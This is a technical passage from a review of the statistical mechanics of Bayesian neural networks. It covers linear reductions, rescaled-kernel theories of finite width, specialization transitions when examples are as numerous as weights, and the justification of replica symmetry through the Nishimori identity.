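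Kernel regression can reach the same error. The nonlinear part of the kernel already acts as a ridge, so the explicit ridge has to be smaller and may even have to be negative. In an example from Cui and colleagues, with the activation tanh(2x) in the teacher and a kernel derived from the sign activation, the best explicit ridge is about −0.24. For classification, linear methods are very slightly worse than optimal. On a teacher with two hidden layers, the predicted error rate of logistic regression was within about 10⁻⁴ of the optimum.

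They also compared the predicted test error with direct samples from the posterior, using a one-hidden-layer network with d = k = 1,000 and a ReLU activation shifted to have zero mean. They found good agreement for 20 teachers, after discarding 15,000 sampling steps and averaging over another 15,000. In another experiment, where the teachers had 500 inputs and 700 neurons per hidden layer, ridge regression matched the predicted optimum, and a network with 1,500 neurons per layer trained by gradient descent did no better. These experiments test the free energy only indirectly, through prediction error, but together they make a serious mistake in the replica formula unlikely.

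### Proofs of the reduction

In 2023, Camilli and colleagues proved the reduction for one hidden layer in a different limit. The difference between the free entropies per example of the network and the linear model is at most of order

√[ (1 + n/d)(n/k + n/d^(3/2) + 1/√d) ].

When n and d grow in proportion, this goes to zero only if k is much larger than n, so the theorem does not cover the proportional regime.

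The 2025 proof by Camilli and colleagues covers any fixed number of layers. They define a family of learning problems with a parameter t between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the labels come from the full network. At t = 1 they come from a network without the last hidden layer, with its output multiplied by μ_L and Gaussian noise of variance ν_L added. Between these points, the output is a weighted sum of the two. The proof uses the self-averaging of the free entropy to show that the mutual information per example hardly changes along this path. Repeating the argument removes one layer at a time until a single linear neuron remains, for which Barbier and colleagues had already proved the replica formula.

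The total error is at most of order

(1 + √(n/m) + n/m)/√m,

where m is the smallest of d and the hidden widths. This vanishes whenever n is much smaller than m^(3/2), so the reduction holds somewhat beyond the proportional regime. For m = 1,000, m^(3/2) is about 32,000. The bound has an unspecified constant, however, so this number is only a rough guide to where the reduction might fail.

Like their variance bound, the proof requires an odd, smooth activation, so the results above for the sign activation still rely on the replica calculation and the numerical tests. Camilli and colleagues also prove that the optimal test errors of the network and the linear model converge to each other. Each student in this theorem learns from its own teacher, so the theorem does not establish that ridge regression is optimal on the network's labels. Cui and colleagues support that claim by combining Gaussian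 equivalence with known theorems on linear methods, and they check the result in simulations.

### How a linear network adjusts its scale

Deep linear networks show most clearly what a finite width does when the labels do not fit the prior. With one hidden layer and the activation σ(h) = h, the output is u·x/√d. For fixed readout weights v, the components of u are exactly Gaussian with variance τ = |v|²/k. The network is therefore a Gaussian process with kernel τK, where the scale τ is random and kτ has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The evidence is a one-dimensional integral:

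Z = E_τ[ Gaussian density of y with mean zero and covariance τK + ΔI ].

This is exact for any n, d and k. With more hidden layers, τ is a product of independent variables of the same kind, one per layer. Boris Hanin and Alexander Zlokapa published non-asymptotic results for such networks in 2023. Baglioni and colleagues note that the exact partition function can be written with Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions that includes the densities of such products.

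For large k, the probability density of τ is roughly exp(−(k/2)(τ − 1 − ln τ)). The quantity −(2/k) ln Z then tends to the minimum over τ of

τ − 1 − ln τ + (1/k)[ ln det 2π(τK + ΔI) + yᵀ(τK + ΔI)⁻¹y ].

The first three terms are the cost, in prior probability, of changing the scale. The bracket is twice the Gaussian-process free energy and grows in proportion to n. If k is much larger than n, the cost dominates and τ stays at 1. Otherwise τ adapts to the labels. When Δ is close to zero and K is invertible, the minimum satisfies

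τ² − (1 − n/k)τ − (n/k)ω = 0, with ω = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

The number ω measures how large the labels are compared with what the prior predicts. Labels drawn from the prior have ω close to 1, and then τ = 1 solves the equation at every width. This is why the width had no effect in the matched setting.

Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, used replicas to average over random datasets instead. Their teacher is a fixed vector whose components have a mean square of 1, with label noise of variance Δ₀. The student assumes no noise and gives the components of u a prior variance A, which may be wrong. For n < d, the excess test error of a posterior sample is

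(1 − α₁) + α₁Δ₀/(1 − α₁) + V,

where V is the variance of the student's output under the posterior. At infinite width V = A(1 − α₁), and with one hidden layer

V² = A(1 − α₁)[ (1 − α₁/γ)V + (α₁/γ)(1 − α₁ + Δ₀) ].

This agrees with the exact calculation for a single dataset. For large random datasets, ω tends to [1 + Δ₀/(1 − α₁)]/A, and substituting V = τA(1 − α₁) into the equation for V gives the equation for τ. For L layers, the exponent on the left changes from 2 to L + 1, and the bracket becomes a product over layers. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues report that replica-free methods and simulations confirm the replica-symmetric predictions.

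Suppose α₁ = ½, the labels are noiseless, and the student's prior variance is A = 4, four times too large. At infinite width V is 2. It falls to 1.37 when the hidden layer is as wide as the input, and to 0.58 when it is a tenth as wide. In the limit of a very narrow layer V is 0.5, the value for the correct prior variance. A narrow network can learn the scale of the labels because it has few readout weights, so changing their overall size lowers the prior probability only slightly. If A is greater than 1 + Δ₀/(1 − α₁), narrower and deeper networks always generalize better. If A is smaller, wider and shallower networks generalize better, because a student with a small prior variance already has little posterior variance. For n > d the data determine u completely and width has no effect.

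Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also compared this network with a random-feature model, whose inner weights are fixed at random values. When k is smaller than d, the error of the random-feature model diverges at n = k, even with noiseless labels. Training the inner weights removes this divergence, but for small n/k the leading correction to the infinite-width error is the same in both models. A network's departure from the kernel limit therefore does not by itself show that training its hidden layer has helped.

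### A rescaled kernel for real data

Real labels are rarely typical draws from the prior, so similar rescaling should occur in nonlinear networks. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues, 2022) derives a theory for a given set of inputs and labels. It does not average over datasets, so it does not need replicas.

Pacelli and colleagues' key approximation concerns a single hidden neuron with random weights. They treat the weighted sum of its activations on all n training inputs, Σₘ aₘσ(h(xₘ)) with fixed coefficients aₘ, as Gaussian, on the basis of a central limit theorem for weakly dependent variables. Any combination of the network's outputs then has the same form as in a linear network, so the formula for Z still applies, with K now the nonlinear kernel. The approximation is reasonable when many examples contribute to the sum,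 but fails if one coefficient is much larger than the rest, since the activation on a single input is not Gaussian.

Under the prior, the outputs are then Gaussian with a random scale τ, as in the linear network. Pacelli and colleagues link this result to Student's t-distribution because the Fourier transform of the outputs' prior distribution has the same algebraic form as a Student's t density. When the assumed label noise is almost zero, τ cancels from the posterior mean and multiplies only the posterior variance. The theory therefore predicts that a narrower network generalizes better if ω < 1 and worse if ω > 1.

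Pacelli and colleagues tested this with one-hidden-layer erf networks on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, using Langevin dynamics to sample the posterior. The test error rose or fell steadily with width, depending on ω, as predicted. They also reduced the prior variance of the readout weights. As the theory predicts, this lowered the error at every width and eventually made the error independent of width.

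For deeper nonlinear networks, the kernel of each layer fluctuates and the next layer transforms these fluctuations nonlinearly. Baglioni and colleagues make an assumption they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz. A Wishart matrix is a sum of products of Gaussian vectors with themselves, which is exactly the form that the kernel of a linear layer has. The ansatz treats the fluctuations of every layer, after they have passed through the later layers, as if they were Wishart too. The kernel of the whole network is then τ₁τ₂…τ_L K, and for equal widths k the free energy follows from minimizing

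Σₗ (τₗ − 1 − ln τₗ) + (1/k)[ ln det 2π(τ₁…τ_L K + ΔI) + yᵀ(τ₁…τ_L K + ΔI)⁻¹y ].

There are only L unknowns, however many weights the network has. Pacelli and colleagues had already proposed an approximate theory for deep networks with two unknowns per layer. Other researchers instead solve for an n × n matrix at every layer.

The theory depends on the probability of rare values of τ as well as typical ones. In a layer of 200 neurons, τ has a standard deviation of 0.1 under the prior, so a posterior value of 0.7 is three standard deviations from the mean. Baglioni and colleagues therefore measured the tails of the prior distribution of the product τ₁…τ_L. The tails were clearly asymmetric, which the ansatz predicts but a Gaussian approximation misses. The measured tails matched the ansatz closely for erf and less well for ReLU, with errors that grew with depth.

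Their posterior experiments used networks with 200 neurons per layer, up to about ten hidden layers, and up to 500 examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a synthetic Gaussian dataset. They generated around ten million samples for each data point. By their measure, the theory explained 95% to 99% of the mean-square difference between the infinite-width predictions and the simulations. In some cases the infinite-width theory even predicted the wrong trend with depth. This is strong evidence that a few scale factors capture most of the effect of finite width on these tasks, although two-class image problems with a few hundred examples are fairly easy.

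### Smaller readouts and stronger feature learning

With the standard readout factor of 1/√k, the rescaling disappears when k is much larger than n. The mean-field factor of 1/k makes the prior variance of the output k times smaller, so the rescaling remains even at infinite width.

The one-hidden-layer formula shows the effect. Replacing K by K/k turns the label term into yᵀK⁻¹y/τ when Δ is close to zero. This no longer vanishes as k grows with the dataset fixed, while the determinant's dependence on τ does. The minimum then satisfies

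τ² − τ − nω = 0.

For 100 examples with ω = 1, τ is 10.5 even at infinite width, compared with 1 under the standard scaling. In a nonlinear network, the labels change the shape of the kernel as well as its scale. *Bayesian Treatment of the Spectrum of the Empirical Kernel* (El Harzli and Cuenca Grau, 2025) cites 2024 work by Alexander van Meegen and Haim Sompolinsky among the studies that have shown strong feature learning in such scalings.

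When Baglioni and colleagues applied their theory to the mean-field scaling, test error improved mainly because of a smaller posterior variance, which shrinks as the width grows. The posterior mean changed much less, so strong feature learning does not necessarily improve the average prediction.

### Where the rescaled kernel is inaccurate

The Wishart ansatz becomes less accurate when the network is deep and n is large compared with k. On Gaussian inputs with n = 2.5k, the predictions deviated noticeably for ReLU networks with more than three hidden layers. For erf networks, the mismatch in test error was at most 5–8%. Baglioni and colleagues expect such errors to build up with each layer, as the error bound of Camilli and colleagues does.

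They also found a more abrupt failure of the theory. For ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, with n = 2.5k and little assumed noise, the training and test errors dropped suddenly at six hidden layers, whereas the theory predicted smooth curves. The drop became more pronounced when they increased n and k together, so it does not appear to be an artefact of small networks. Four sampling algorithms gave consistent results. The samplers could stay on a plateau for up to millions of steps, apparently in equilibrium, before moving to the state with lower error. A single scale factor per layer evidently does not capture the difference between the two states.

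El Harzli and Cuenca Grau study a regime with more data, which they call sublinear width. Here n grows like the product kd and so becomes much larger than both k and d. They state that predictions from a rescaled kernel are inaccurate in this regime, and propose instead estimating the mean and variance of the network's predictions from the eigenvalue distribution of its random kernel.

When k is proportional to d, this is the quadratic-data regime, where Gaussian equivalence also fails. Cui and colleagues trained a network on order d² examples from a teacher with 30 inputs and 20 hidden neurons. Its test error fell to about 10⁻⁵. Kernel regression, which could learn only a quadratic approximation of the teacher, had an error about a thousand times larger, and ridge regression had a larger error still.

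## Which order parameters matter when examples are as numerous as weights?

In the quadratic-data regime, where k grows like d and n like d², the student has enough examples to learn the nonlinear part of each hidden neuron, which acted only as noise in the proportional regime. Barbier and colleagues calculated the free energy in this regime for a matched student with one hidden layer. It depends on two kinds of order parameter. The quadratic overlap R₂ measures how well the student has learned the quadratic part of the target. The neuron overlap Q(v) measures how closely the student's neurons with readout weight v align with their counterparts in the teacher. Q(v) is zero until the dataset reaches a critical size, and then it can jump close to 1.

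### From infinitely many overlaps to a few

The calculation expands the activation in Hermite polynomials, which begin with He₁(h) = h, He₂(h) = h² − 1 and He₃(h) = h³ − 3h:

σ(h) = Σₗ (μₗ/l!) Heₗ(h), with μₗ = E[σ(h) Heₗ(h)]

for a standard Gaussian variable h. For simplicity, suppose that σ has zero mean, so that μ₀ = 0. The polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so the term of degree l contributes μₗ²/l! to the variance of σ(h). For ReLU with its mean subtracted, the linear term makes up 73% of the variance, the quadratic term 23%, and all the higher terms together only 3%. Odd activations such as tanh have no quadratic term.

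If h and h′ have unit variance and covariance c, the average of Heₗ(h)Heₗ(h′) is l! cˡ. The outputs of replicas a and b on the same random input therefore have covariance

E[λᵃλᵇ] = Σₗ (μₗ²/l!) Rₗ, with Rₗ = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ Ωᵢⱼˡ,

where Ωᵢⱼ is the overlap between neuron i of one replica and neuron j of the other. All replicas have the teacher's readout weights v here. There are only k readout weights, so learning them changes the free energy per example by a negligible amount, of order 1/d.

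This leaves an infinite series of overlaps Rₗ, which depend on a matrix Ω with k² entries, about as many as there are examples. The saddle-point method needs far fewer variables. The calculation is still possible because most of the series simplifies when d is large.

The linear overlap R₁ compares the vectors Wᵀv/√k of the two replicas. Each vector has only d components, and on the order of d² examples determine it almost perfectly, so R₁ = 1.

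The cubic part of the target is a table of about d³/6 coefficients. For d = 200 that is 1.35 million, so a student with 120,000 examples cannot learn them one at a time. But all of them come from the same kd weights (20,000 for k = 100), so the student can learn them by finding the weights themselves. Barbier and colleagues assume that each student neuron can align with at most one teacher neuron. Every other pair has an overlap of order 1/√d, and as in the proportional regime, the cubes of these overlaps are too small to matter even when added up. Only the aligned pairs remain, and neurons with the same readout weight share the same overlap, so

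Rₗ = E_v[v² Q(v)ˡ] for l ≥ 3.

The quadratic overlap R₂ does not simplify in this way and has to remain a separate order parameter. The square of a small overlap is of order 1/d, but k² of these squares can add up to k/d, which stays of order one. A student can therefore learn the quadratic part of the target by adjusting many small overlaps together, without aligning any neuron.

With g(x) = Σₗ μₗ²xˡ/l!, summed over l ≥ 3, and v̄ for the mean readout weight, the test error in excess of the noise is

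ε = (μ₂²/2)(1 + γv̄² − R₂) + g(1) − E_v[v² g(Q(v))].

If all readout weights are equal, R₂ and a single number Q determine the error. With Gaussian readout weights, Q is a function of v.

### Permutations and rotations of the hidden layer

If the readout weights are equal, a student can reproduce the teacher with its neurons in any of k! orders, so the posterior has k! equivalent regions. ln Z therefore equals the logarithm of one region's contribution plus ln k!. For k = 100, ln k! is about 364. With d = 200 and α₂ = 3 there are 120,000 examples, so the permutations add 0.003 to the free entropy per example. This amount shrinks as the network grows at fixed ratios, because ln k! grows like k ln k while the number of examples grows like k². For k = 10,000 it is 0.00007. We can therefore ignore the other orders and number the student's neurons to match the teacher's.

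If the activation is purely quadratic, the readout weights are equal and the prior is Gaussian, multiplying W by any k × k rotation matrix changes neither the labels nor the prior probability. For k = 100, a rotation has 4,950 free angles, about a quarter of the number of weights, and the number of angles grows like d². *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* concludes that this symmetry prevents specialisation, since the posterior spreads over all the rotated copies of the teacher. A cubic or higher term in the activation breaks the symmetry. So does a prior that allows only weights of +1 and −1, because rotating a binary matrix generally produces one that is not binary.

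### The purely quadratic network

Antoine Maillard and co-authors solved the purely quadratic case with Gaussian weights in 2024. They used the fact that the labels depend on the weights only through the d × d matrix

S = Wᵀ diag(v) W / √(kd),

and that this dependence is linear. Learning the network is therefore linear regression with the d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries of S as unknowns. The entries are not independent under the prior, since S is a Wishart matrix (with signs, if some readout weights are negative). In the notation used here, the free entropy per example is

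E[ln Z]/n → −½[ln 2π(Δ + ε) + 1] + (1/4α₂)(1 + γv̄² − R₂) r₂ − ι(r₂)/α₂.

The first term is the log-probability that a student with excess error ε typically gives to a label. The other two measure the entropy of S. They come from a simpler problem called matrix denoising, in which one observes √r₂ S + Z, where Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise, and tries to recover S. The function ι(r₂) is the mutual information between S and this observation, divided by d². The saddle-point equations are

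r₂ = α₂μ₂²/(Δ + ε) and 1 + γv̄² − R₂ = mmse(r₂),

where mmse is the smallest possible mean squared error in recovering S. As in linear regression, the whole dataset is worth one noisy observation of the unknown, here the matrix S.

Computing mmse and ι requires a matrix integral. The prior of S does not change when its eigenvectors rotate, so part of the calculation is an average over all rotations O of exp((d/2) Tr[OAOᵀB]) for two d × d matrices A and B. This is the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber (HCIZ) or spherical integral. Its large-d limit is known in principle but rarely computable. In matrix denoising, fortunately, it reduces to a formula that contains only the density ρ of the eigenvalues of the observed matrix:

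mmse(r) = (1/r)[1 − (4π²/3) ∫ ρ(y)³ dy].

Integrating mmse/4 from 0 to r gives ι(r).

We can check the formula for a mean readout weight of zero in the limit k ≫ d, where the entries of S become independent Gaussian variables. The eigenvalue density is then a semicircle of variance 1 + r, the integral is 3/(4π²(1 + r)), and mmse(r) = 1/(1 + r), as for a single Gaussian weight. With the activation (h² − 1)/√2, the saddle-point equations become exactly those of linear regression, with α₁ replaced by 2α₂, the number of examples per entry of S. With n = d² and Δ = 0.5, the excess error is again 0.281.

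### Matrices in the entropy calculation

For a general activation, the calculation requires the volume of weight space with given values of R₂ and Q(v). The neuron overlaps Q(v) are sums over individual weights, so if they were the only constraint, the integral would split into one-weight integrals, as in linear regression. But the integral does not split when R₂ is also fixed, because R₂ = Tr(SᵃSᵇ)/d is of fourth degree in the weights and couples every pair of neurons to every pair of input components.

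One can treat the matrices S as the variables instead, since R₂ is only quadratic in them, but their distribution is then difficult to handle. With d = 200 and k = 100, the 20,100 distinct entries of S are functions of just 20,000 weights, and fixing the neuron overlaps between replicas correlates the replicas' matrices in a complicated way.

Barbier and colleagues replace this distribution by a simpler one. In their approximation, each replica's S is a Wishart matrix built from Gaussian weights, whatever the true prior is. They then multiply the joint density by exp((dτ/2) Tr SᵃSᵇ) for each pair of replicas, which makes the matrices resemble one another. The strength τ follows from moment matching. Given the neuron overlaps, one can calculate the true mean of Tr(SᵃSᵇ)/d exactly, and it is E_v[v²Q(v)²] + γv̄². The simplified distribution has the same mean if

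mmse(τ) = 1 − E_v[v²Q(v)²].

After this replacement, the integral over S is another matrix-denoising problem, which the spherical integral solves. This step remains valid for binary weights because the spherical integral acts on the simplified Wishart matrices, not on the weights. The prior enters through the entropy of Q(v).

In earlier work on a related matrix problem, Ayaka Sakata and Yoshiyuki Kabashima used a matrix with independent Gaussian entries in place of the Wishart matrix. Barbier and colleagues report that keeping the Wishart correlations brings the predictions closer to simulations. However, moment matching guarantees agreement with the true distribution on only one average, and the two may differ in other ways that affect the free energy.

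### The free entropy term by term

The full formula for Gaussian label noise is

E[ln Z]/n → −½[ln 2π(Δ + ε) + 1]
+ (γ/α₂) E_v[ψ(r(v)) − Q(v)r(v)/2]
+ (1/4α₂)(1 + γv̄² − R₂) r₂
+ (1/α₂)[ι(τ) − ι(τ + r₂)].

It must be stationary in R₂, r₂, Q(v) and r(v), and the solution with the largest value gives the free entropy.

- The first line measures how well the student predicts a label. Both kinds of overlap enter it through ε.
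- The second line is the entropy of the neuron overlaps. The function ψ is the one from linear regression, the free entropy of a single weight observed with signal-to-noise ratio r(v), and it is the only place where the prior of the weights appears explicitly. The factor γ/α₂ is the number of weights per example.
- The last two lines are the entropy of S. Aligned neurons already reveal part of S, as much as an observation with signal-to-noise ratio τ would. The difference ι(τ + r₂) − ι(τ) is what the data add to that.

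If Q(v) = 0 for every v, then τ = 0 and the formula reduces to that of the quadratic network, with g(1) as additional label noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal solution because it is the same for any independent weights with mean zero and unit variance, including Gaussian and binary weights. If μ₂ is also zero, more data does not reduce the error until neurons specialise. Before then, the student has learned only the linear part of the target, as at the upper end of the proportional regime.

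The derivation assumes replica symmetry, which the match between teacher and student justifies.

### A transition worked out

The formula is simplest for the activation σ(h) = He₃(h)/√6. Then g(x) = x³, and μ₁ and μ₂ are zero. R₂ has no effect on the output, so r₂ = 0 and the terms in ι cancel. Take Gaussian weights, readout weights all equal to 1, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. The excess error is ε = 1 − Q³. As in linear regression, the stationary value of r is Q/(1 − Q), and substituting it leaves a function of Q alone. Relative to the state with Q = 0, the free entropy per example is

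½ ln[(1 + Δ)/(1 + Δ − Q³)] + (γ/2α₂)[Q + ln(1 − Q)].

The first term is the gain from better predictions. The second is negative and measures the volume of weight space lost by aligning.

For small Q, the gain is proportional to Q³ and the loss to Q². A slight alignment therefore always costs more than it gains, however many examples there are, and Q = 0 remains a local maximum for every α₂. The overlap can only become positive by a jump. Setting the derivative to zero gives the other stationary points:

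α₂ = γ(1 + Δ − Q³)/(3Q(1 − Q)).

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.601 at Q = 0.71, so there is no aligned solution with less data than this. Above 0.601 there are two aligned solutions. The one with the larger overlap is a local maximum, and the other is the lowest point of the barrier between that maximum and Q = 0.

| α₂ | Overlap Q of the aligned solution | Free entropy per example, relative to Q = 0 | Excess error |
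|---|---|---|---|
| 0.601 | 0.71 | −0.023 | 0.64 |
| 0.641 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.252 | 0.10 |

The aligned solution becomes dominant at α₂ = 0.641, where the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.86 and the excess error drops from 1 to 0.37. For d = 200 and k = 100, this happens at about 25,600 examples, or 1.28 per weight. Aligning adds 0.547 nats per weight to the free energy, and each example offsets 0.427 nats, so the two balance at 1.28 examples per weight. Between 24,000 and 25,600 examples, the aligned state is metastable and occupies too little volume to matter.

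### Unequal readout weights

A teacher neuron with a larger readout weight has more influence on the labels, so the student can find it with less data. Suppose the readout weights in the same example are instead ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 in equal numbers, which again have unit variance. The formula then has one overlap for the strong neurons and one for the weak, and solving it numerically gives two transitions. The strong neurons specialise at α₂ = 0.37, where their overlap jumps to 0.81 and the excess error falls from 1 to 0.53. The weak neurons specialise only at α₂ = 0.92, with an overlap of 0.72, and the error falls only from 0.17 to 0.12. Unequal readouts lower the first transition from α₂ = 0.64 to 0.37 but delay complete specialisation.

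Barbier and colleagues find the same pattern for ReLU and tanh(2x). With Gaussian readout weights, no two neurons have readout weights of equal magnitude, and the theory predicts a continuous sequence of transitions in which neurons with smaller and smaller readout weights align as the amount of data increases.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive the neuron overlaps without replicas, for activations with μ₂ = 0. They single out one neuron and treat the student's uncertainty about all the others as Gaussian noise of variance ε. What remains is a single-neuron problem with signal-to-noise ratio

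λ = α₂v²/(γ(Δ + ε)),

and the overlap is the value of Q that maximizes λg(Q) + Q + ln(1 − Q). For the cubic activation this is positive only if λ exceeds 1.456. The error ε depends in turn on the overlaps, so one has to solve for both together.

The solutions of these equations are the stationary points of the replica formula, but the equations do not always determine which solution is correct. In the example with equal readouts, Q = 0 and the aligned solution both satisfy them for α₂ between about 0.60 and 0.80. Locating the transition, at α₂ = 0.64, requires comparing the two solutions' free entropies. Nguyen and Barbier note that their equations can have several solutions, although they found only one in each of their experiments.

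Their method also covers readout weights that the replica calculation does not, such as those that fall off as a power of the neuron's rank, vᵢ ∝ i^(−β). For β > ½, the number of neurons the student can learn grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)), and the test error is proportional to this number times d/n. With β = 1, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of learned neurons and halves the error. Once n is much larger than k^(2β)d, the student has learned all k neurons and the error falls like 1/n. For k = 100, d = 200 and β = 1, k^(2β)d is two million examples, a hundred times the number of weights.

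### Tests against posterior samples

Barbier and colleagues tested the theory mainly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. Most runs started at or near the teacher's weights, because samplers that start from random weights can take exponentially long to find a state aligned with the teacher.

Experiments with d = 200, k = 100 and Δ = 0.1 measured the test error, averaged over 12 datasets, for ReLU and tanh(2x), each with equal, four-valued and Gaussian readout weights. The errors closely followed the predicted aligned solution, as did the individual overlaps Q(v), including the order in which strong and weak neurons aligned. Agreement was also good for binary weights, in experiments that used a different sampler, d = 150 and three polynomial activations, including the cubic one.

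Because these runs start at the teacher, a sampler that stays near it confirms the properties of the aligned state, but not that this state outweighs the unaligned one. Barbier and colleagues observe that HMC follows the aligned solution even where it is only metastable according to the theory. Support for the predicted location of the transition therefore comes mostly from the calculated free entropies. Runs that move away from the teacher are more informative. For ReLU with equal readouts and α₂ = 1, the sampler started at the teacher's weights, but R₃, R₄ and R₅ decayed to zero while R₂ settled at its predicted value. With α₂ = 3 and Gaussian readouts, the higher overlaps stayed positive and also matched the theory.

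Barbier and colleagues tested the assumption of jointly Gaussian outputs directly by training a ReLU network with d = 300 and α₂ = 3, which corresponds to 270,000 examples. The histograms of the teacher's output, and of the part of the student's output uncorrelated with it, both matched the predicted Gaussian curves. For t₀ and t₁ between 0 and 1, the average of exp(t₀λ⁰ + t₁λ¹), where λ⁰ is the teacher's output and λ¹ the student's, differed from its Gaussian value by a mean relative error of 1.5%. These results are good evidence that the assumption holds for a teacher and one student, but they provide little evidence about rare, very large outputs.

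Another experiment measured how much learning the inner weights improves prediction. It compared the Bayesian network (d = 150, k = 75) with a random-feature model fitted with a tuned ridge penalty. The random-feature model had 33,750 fixed random neurons, and so about three times as many trainable weights as the entire Bayesian network. The Bayesian network, sampled from near the teacher, still had a lower test error for both ReLU and tanh(2x).

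For real inputs, Barbier and colleagues reduced the MNIST digits to 12 × 12 pixels, which gives d = 144 and a maximum α₂ of about 2.9 with all 60,000 training images. A random tanh(2x) network supplied the labels. The theory treats the images as Gaussian vectors with the same covariance matrix. For Gaussian weights this changes only ψ, which becomes

ψ(r) = ½ ∫ [rs − ln(1 + rs)] ρ_C(s) ds,

where ρ_C is the density of the eigenvalues of the covariance. The predictions were accurate except at small α₂. Barbier and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a few very large eigenvalues, which the density does not register. The experiment supports the Gaussian treatment of realistic inputs, but not of realistic labels, since the network never had to recognize a digit. For activations with a quadratic term, the theory does not yet cover correlated inputs, because the matrix to denoise is no longer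 rotation-invariant.

### More than one hidden layer

Depth multiplies the order parameters. With two hidden layers, the linear part of the first activation lets the student learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either factor, so the product needs an overlap of its own. With more layers, every run of consecutive weight matrices would need one. Barbier and colleagues therefore restrict the activation:

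| Hidden layers | Condition on the activation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | μ₀ = 0, which they later relax | ReLU, tanh |
| 2 | μ₀ = μ₂ = 0 | tanh |
| 3 or more | μ₀ = μ₁ = μ₂ = 0 | tanh with its linear part removed |

They say that the restrictions are practical and not a limit of the method.

Under the last condition, no matrix integrals appear. With equal readout weights there is one overlap per layer, and if the activation has unit variance, the excess error is 1 − g(Q_L g(Q_{L−1} … g(Q₁))). The error falls only if every layer aligns, so all the layers specialize at once. We can extend the cubic example to two hidden layers, each half as wide as the input. The excess error is then 1 − Q₂³Q₁⁹, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the overlaps of the first and second layers, and the free entropy contains a volume penalty for each layer. Maximizing the free entropy gives a transition at α₂ = 1.64, or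 2.2 examples per weight, compared with 1.28 for one hidden layer. Both overlaps jump to about 0.99, and the excess error falls from 1 to 0.09. Barbier and colleagues also find that deeper teachers need more data per layer.

In a tanh network with two hidden layers, each layer can specialise separately. With Gaussian readout weights, the first layer aligns before the second, both in the theory and in HMC runs at d = 200. The tests for three layers are weaker because most used only d = 50. Two of the points used d = 30 because the sampler did not move from its starting point in larger networks.

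### How exact the formula is

Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the one-layer formula is exact when μ₂ = 0, and they give a partial proof for a special case. They are also confident about the formula for three or more layers. They leave open whether the formulas that involve matrix integrals are exact, including those for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and tanh networks with two. In their earlier paper, they did not expect the formulas to be exact.

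The purely quadratic network with Gaussian weights, for which a rigorous solution exists, casts doubt on the general formula. Rotational symmetry forces Q to be zero for any amount of data, but the formula has its maximum at a positive Q when k is smaller than about d. Its free entropy is still within about 1% of the correct value, because the formula hardly changes with Q. Barbier and colleagues suggest that numerical errors in the spherical integrals might be responsible for the positive Q, since the maximum is correctly at Q = 0 for wider networks. If the formula itself is at fault, the error would be serious for the order parameters despite the accurate free entropy, because the formula would predict specialisation where none can occur.

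There is still no complete proof for generic activations. Nguyen and Barbier describe their derivation as non-rigorous. They prove one of its assumptions for equal readout weights, that the overlap between a student neuron and any teacher neuron other than its counterpart is typically of order 1/√d. They do not prove that each neuron's overlap with its counterpart concentrates around a single value, or that the other neurons' contributions act as Gaussian noise. Their equations agree with the replica result for μ₂ = 0, but both derivations rely on similar Gaussian assumptions, so the agreement supports the algebra more than the assumptions.

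## When is replica symmetry justified?

The replica formulas so far assume replica symmetry, which means that the overlap between two independent posterior samples barely depends on which samples or dataset are drawn. There are two main arguments for this assumption. First, in the matched setting, Bayes' rule makes the teacher interchangeable with a posterior sample, which limits how much the overlap can vary. Second, the log-posterior may be concave in the unknowns, so that the posterior has a single peak. This second argument works even if the student's prior is wrong, and it covers the kernel limit.

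### What the claim means

For a single neuron with d weights, the overlap of replicas a and b is Qᵃᵇ = wᵃ·wᵇ/d, where index 0 denotes the teacher. Under replica symmetry, the variance of Q¹² goes to zero as d grows. In matched linear regression with α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the average of Q¹² is 0.719, and random matrix theory gives a variance of about 1.54/d. For d = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.039. Variation between pairs of samples for the same dataset contributes 0.021, and variation between datasets contributes 0.033 (the squares of the two add up to the variance).

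For a single dataset, the variance of Q¹² is

(1/d²) Σᵢⱼ ( ⟨wᵢwⱼ⟩² − ⟨wᵢ⟩²⟨wⱼ⟩² ),

where angle brackets denote the posterior average. The variance is therefore small if most pairs of weights are almost uncorrelated under the posterior.

Symmetries of the network complicate the definition. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with equal readout weights. The student can learn the teacher's neurons in either order, so the posterior has two equivalent peaks. The overlap between the first neurons of two samples is then high half the time and near zero otherwise, however large d is. This failure is harmless because one can fix the order of the neurons. In genuine replica symmetry breaking, posterior samples have several different overlaps even after one removes all known symmetries.

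### The Nishimori identity

The joint probability of a teacher and a dataset factorizes in two ways:

P(θ⁰) P(D | θ⁰) = P(D) P(θ⁰ | D).

On the left, we draw a teacher from the prior and let it generate a dataset. On the right, we draw the dataset first and then draw the teacher from the posterior. Both procedures produce the same pairs. In the matched setting, P(θ⁰ | D) is exactly the posterior that the student uses. Given the dataset, the teacher is therefore one more independent sample from the same distribution as the student replicas θ¹ and θ². So for any function g with a finite average,

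E⟨g(D, θ⁰, θ²)⟩ = E⟨g(D, θ¹, θ²)⟩.

This is the Nishimori identity. Setting g to the overlap shows that the average teacher–student overlap equals the average student–student overlap, and setting g to powers of the overlap shows that the two overlaps have the same distribution. Barbier remarks that the name is not quite accurate, since the original identity in physics concerned models with an additional symmetry, while this one follows from Bayes' rule alone.

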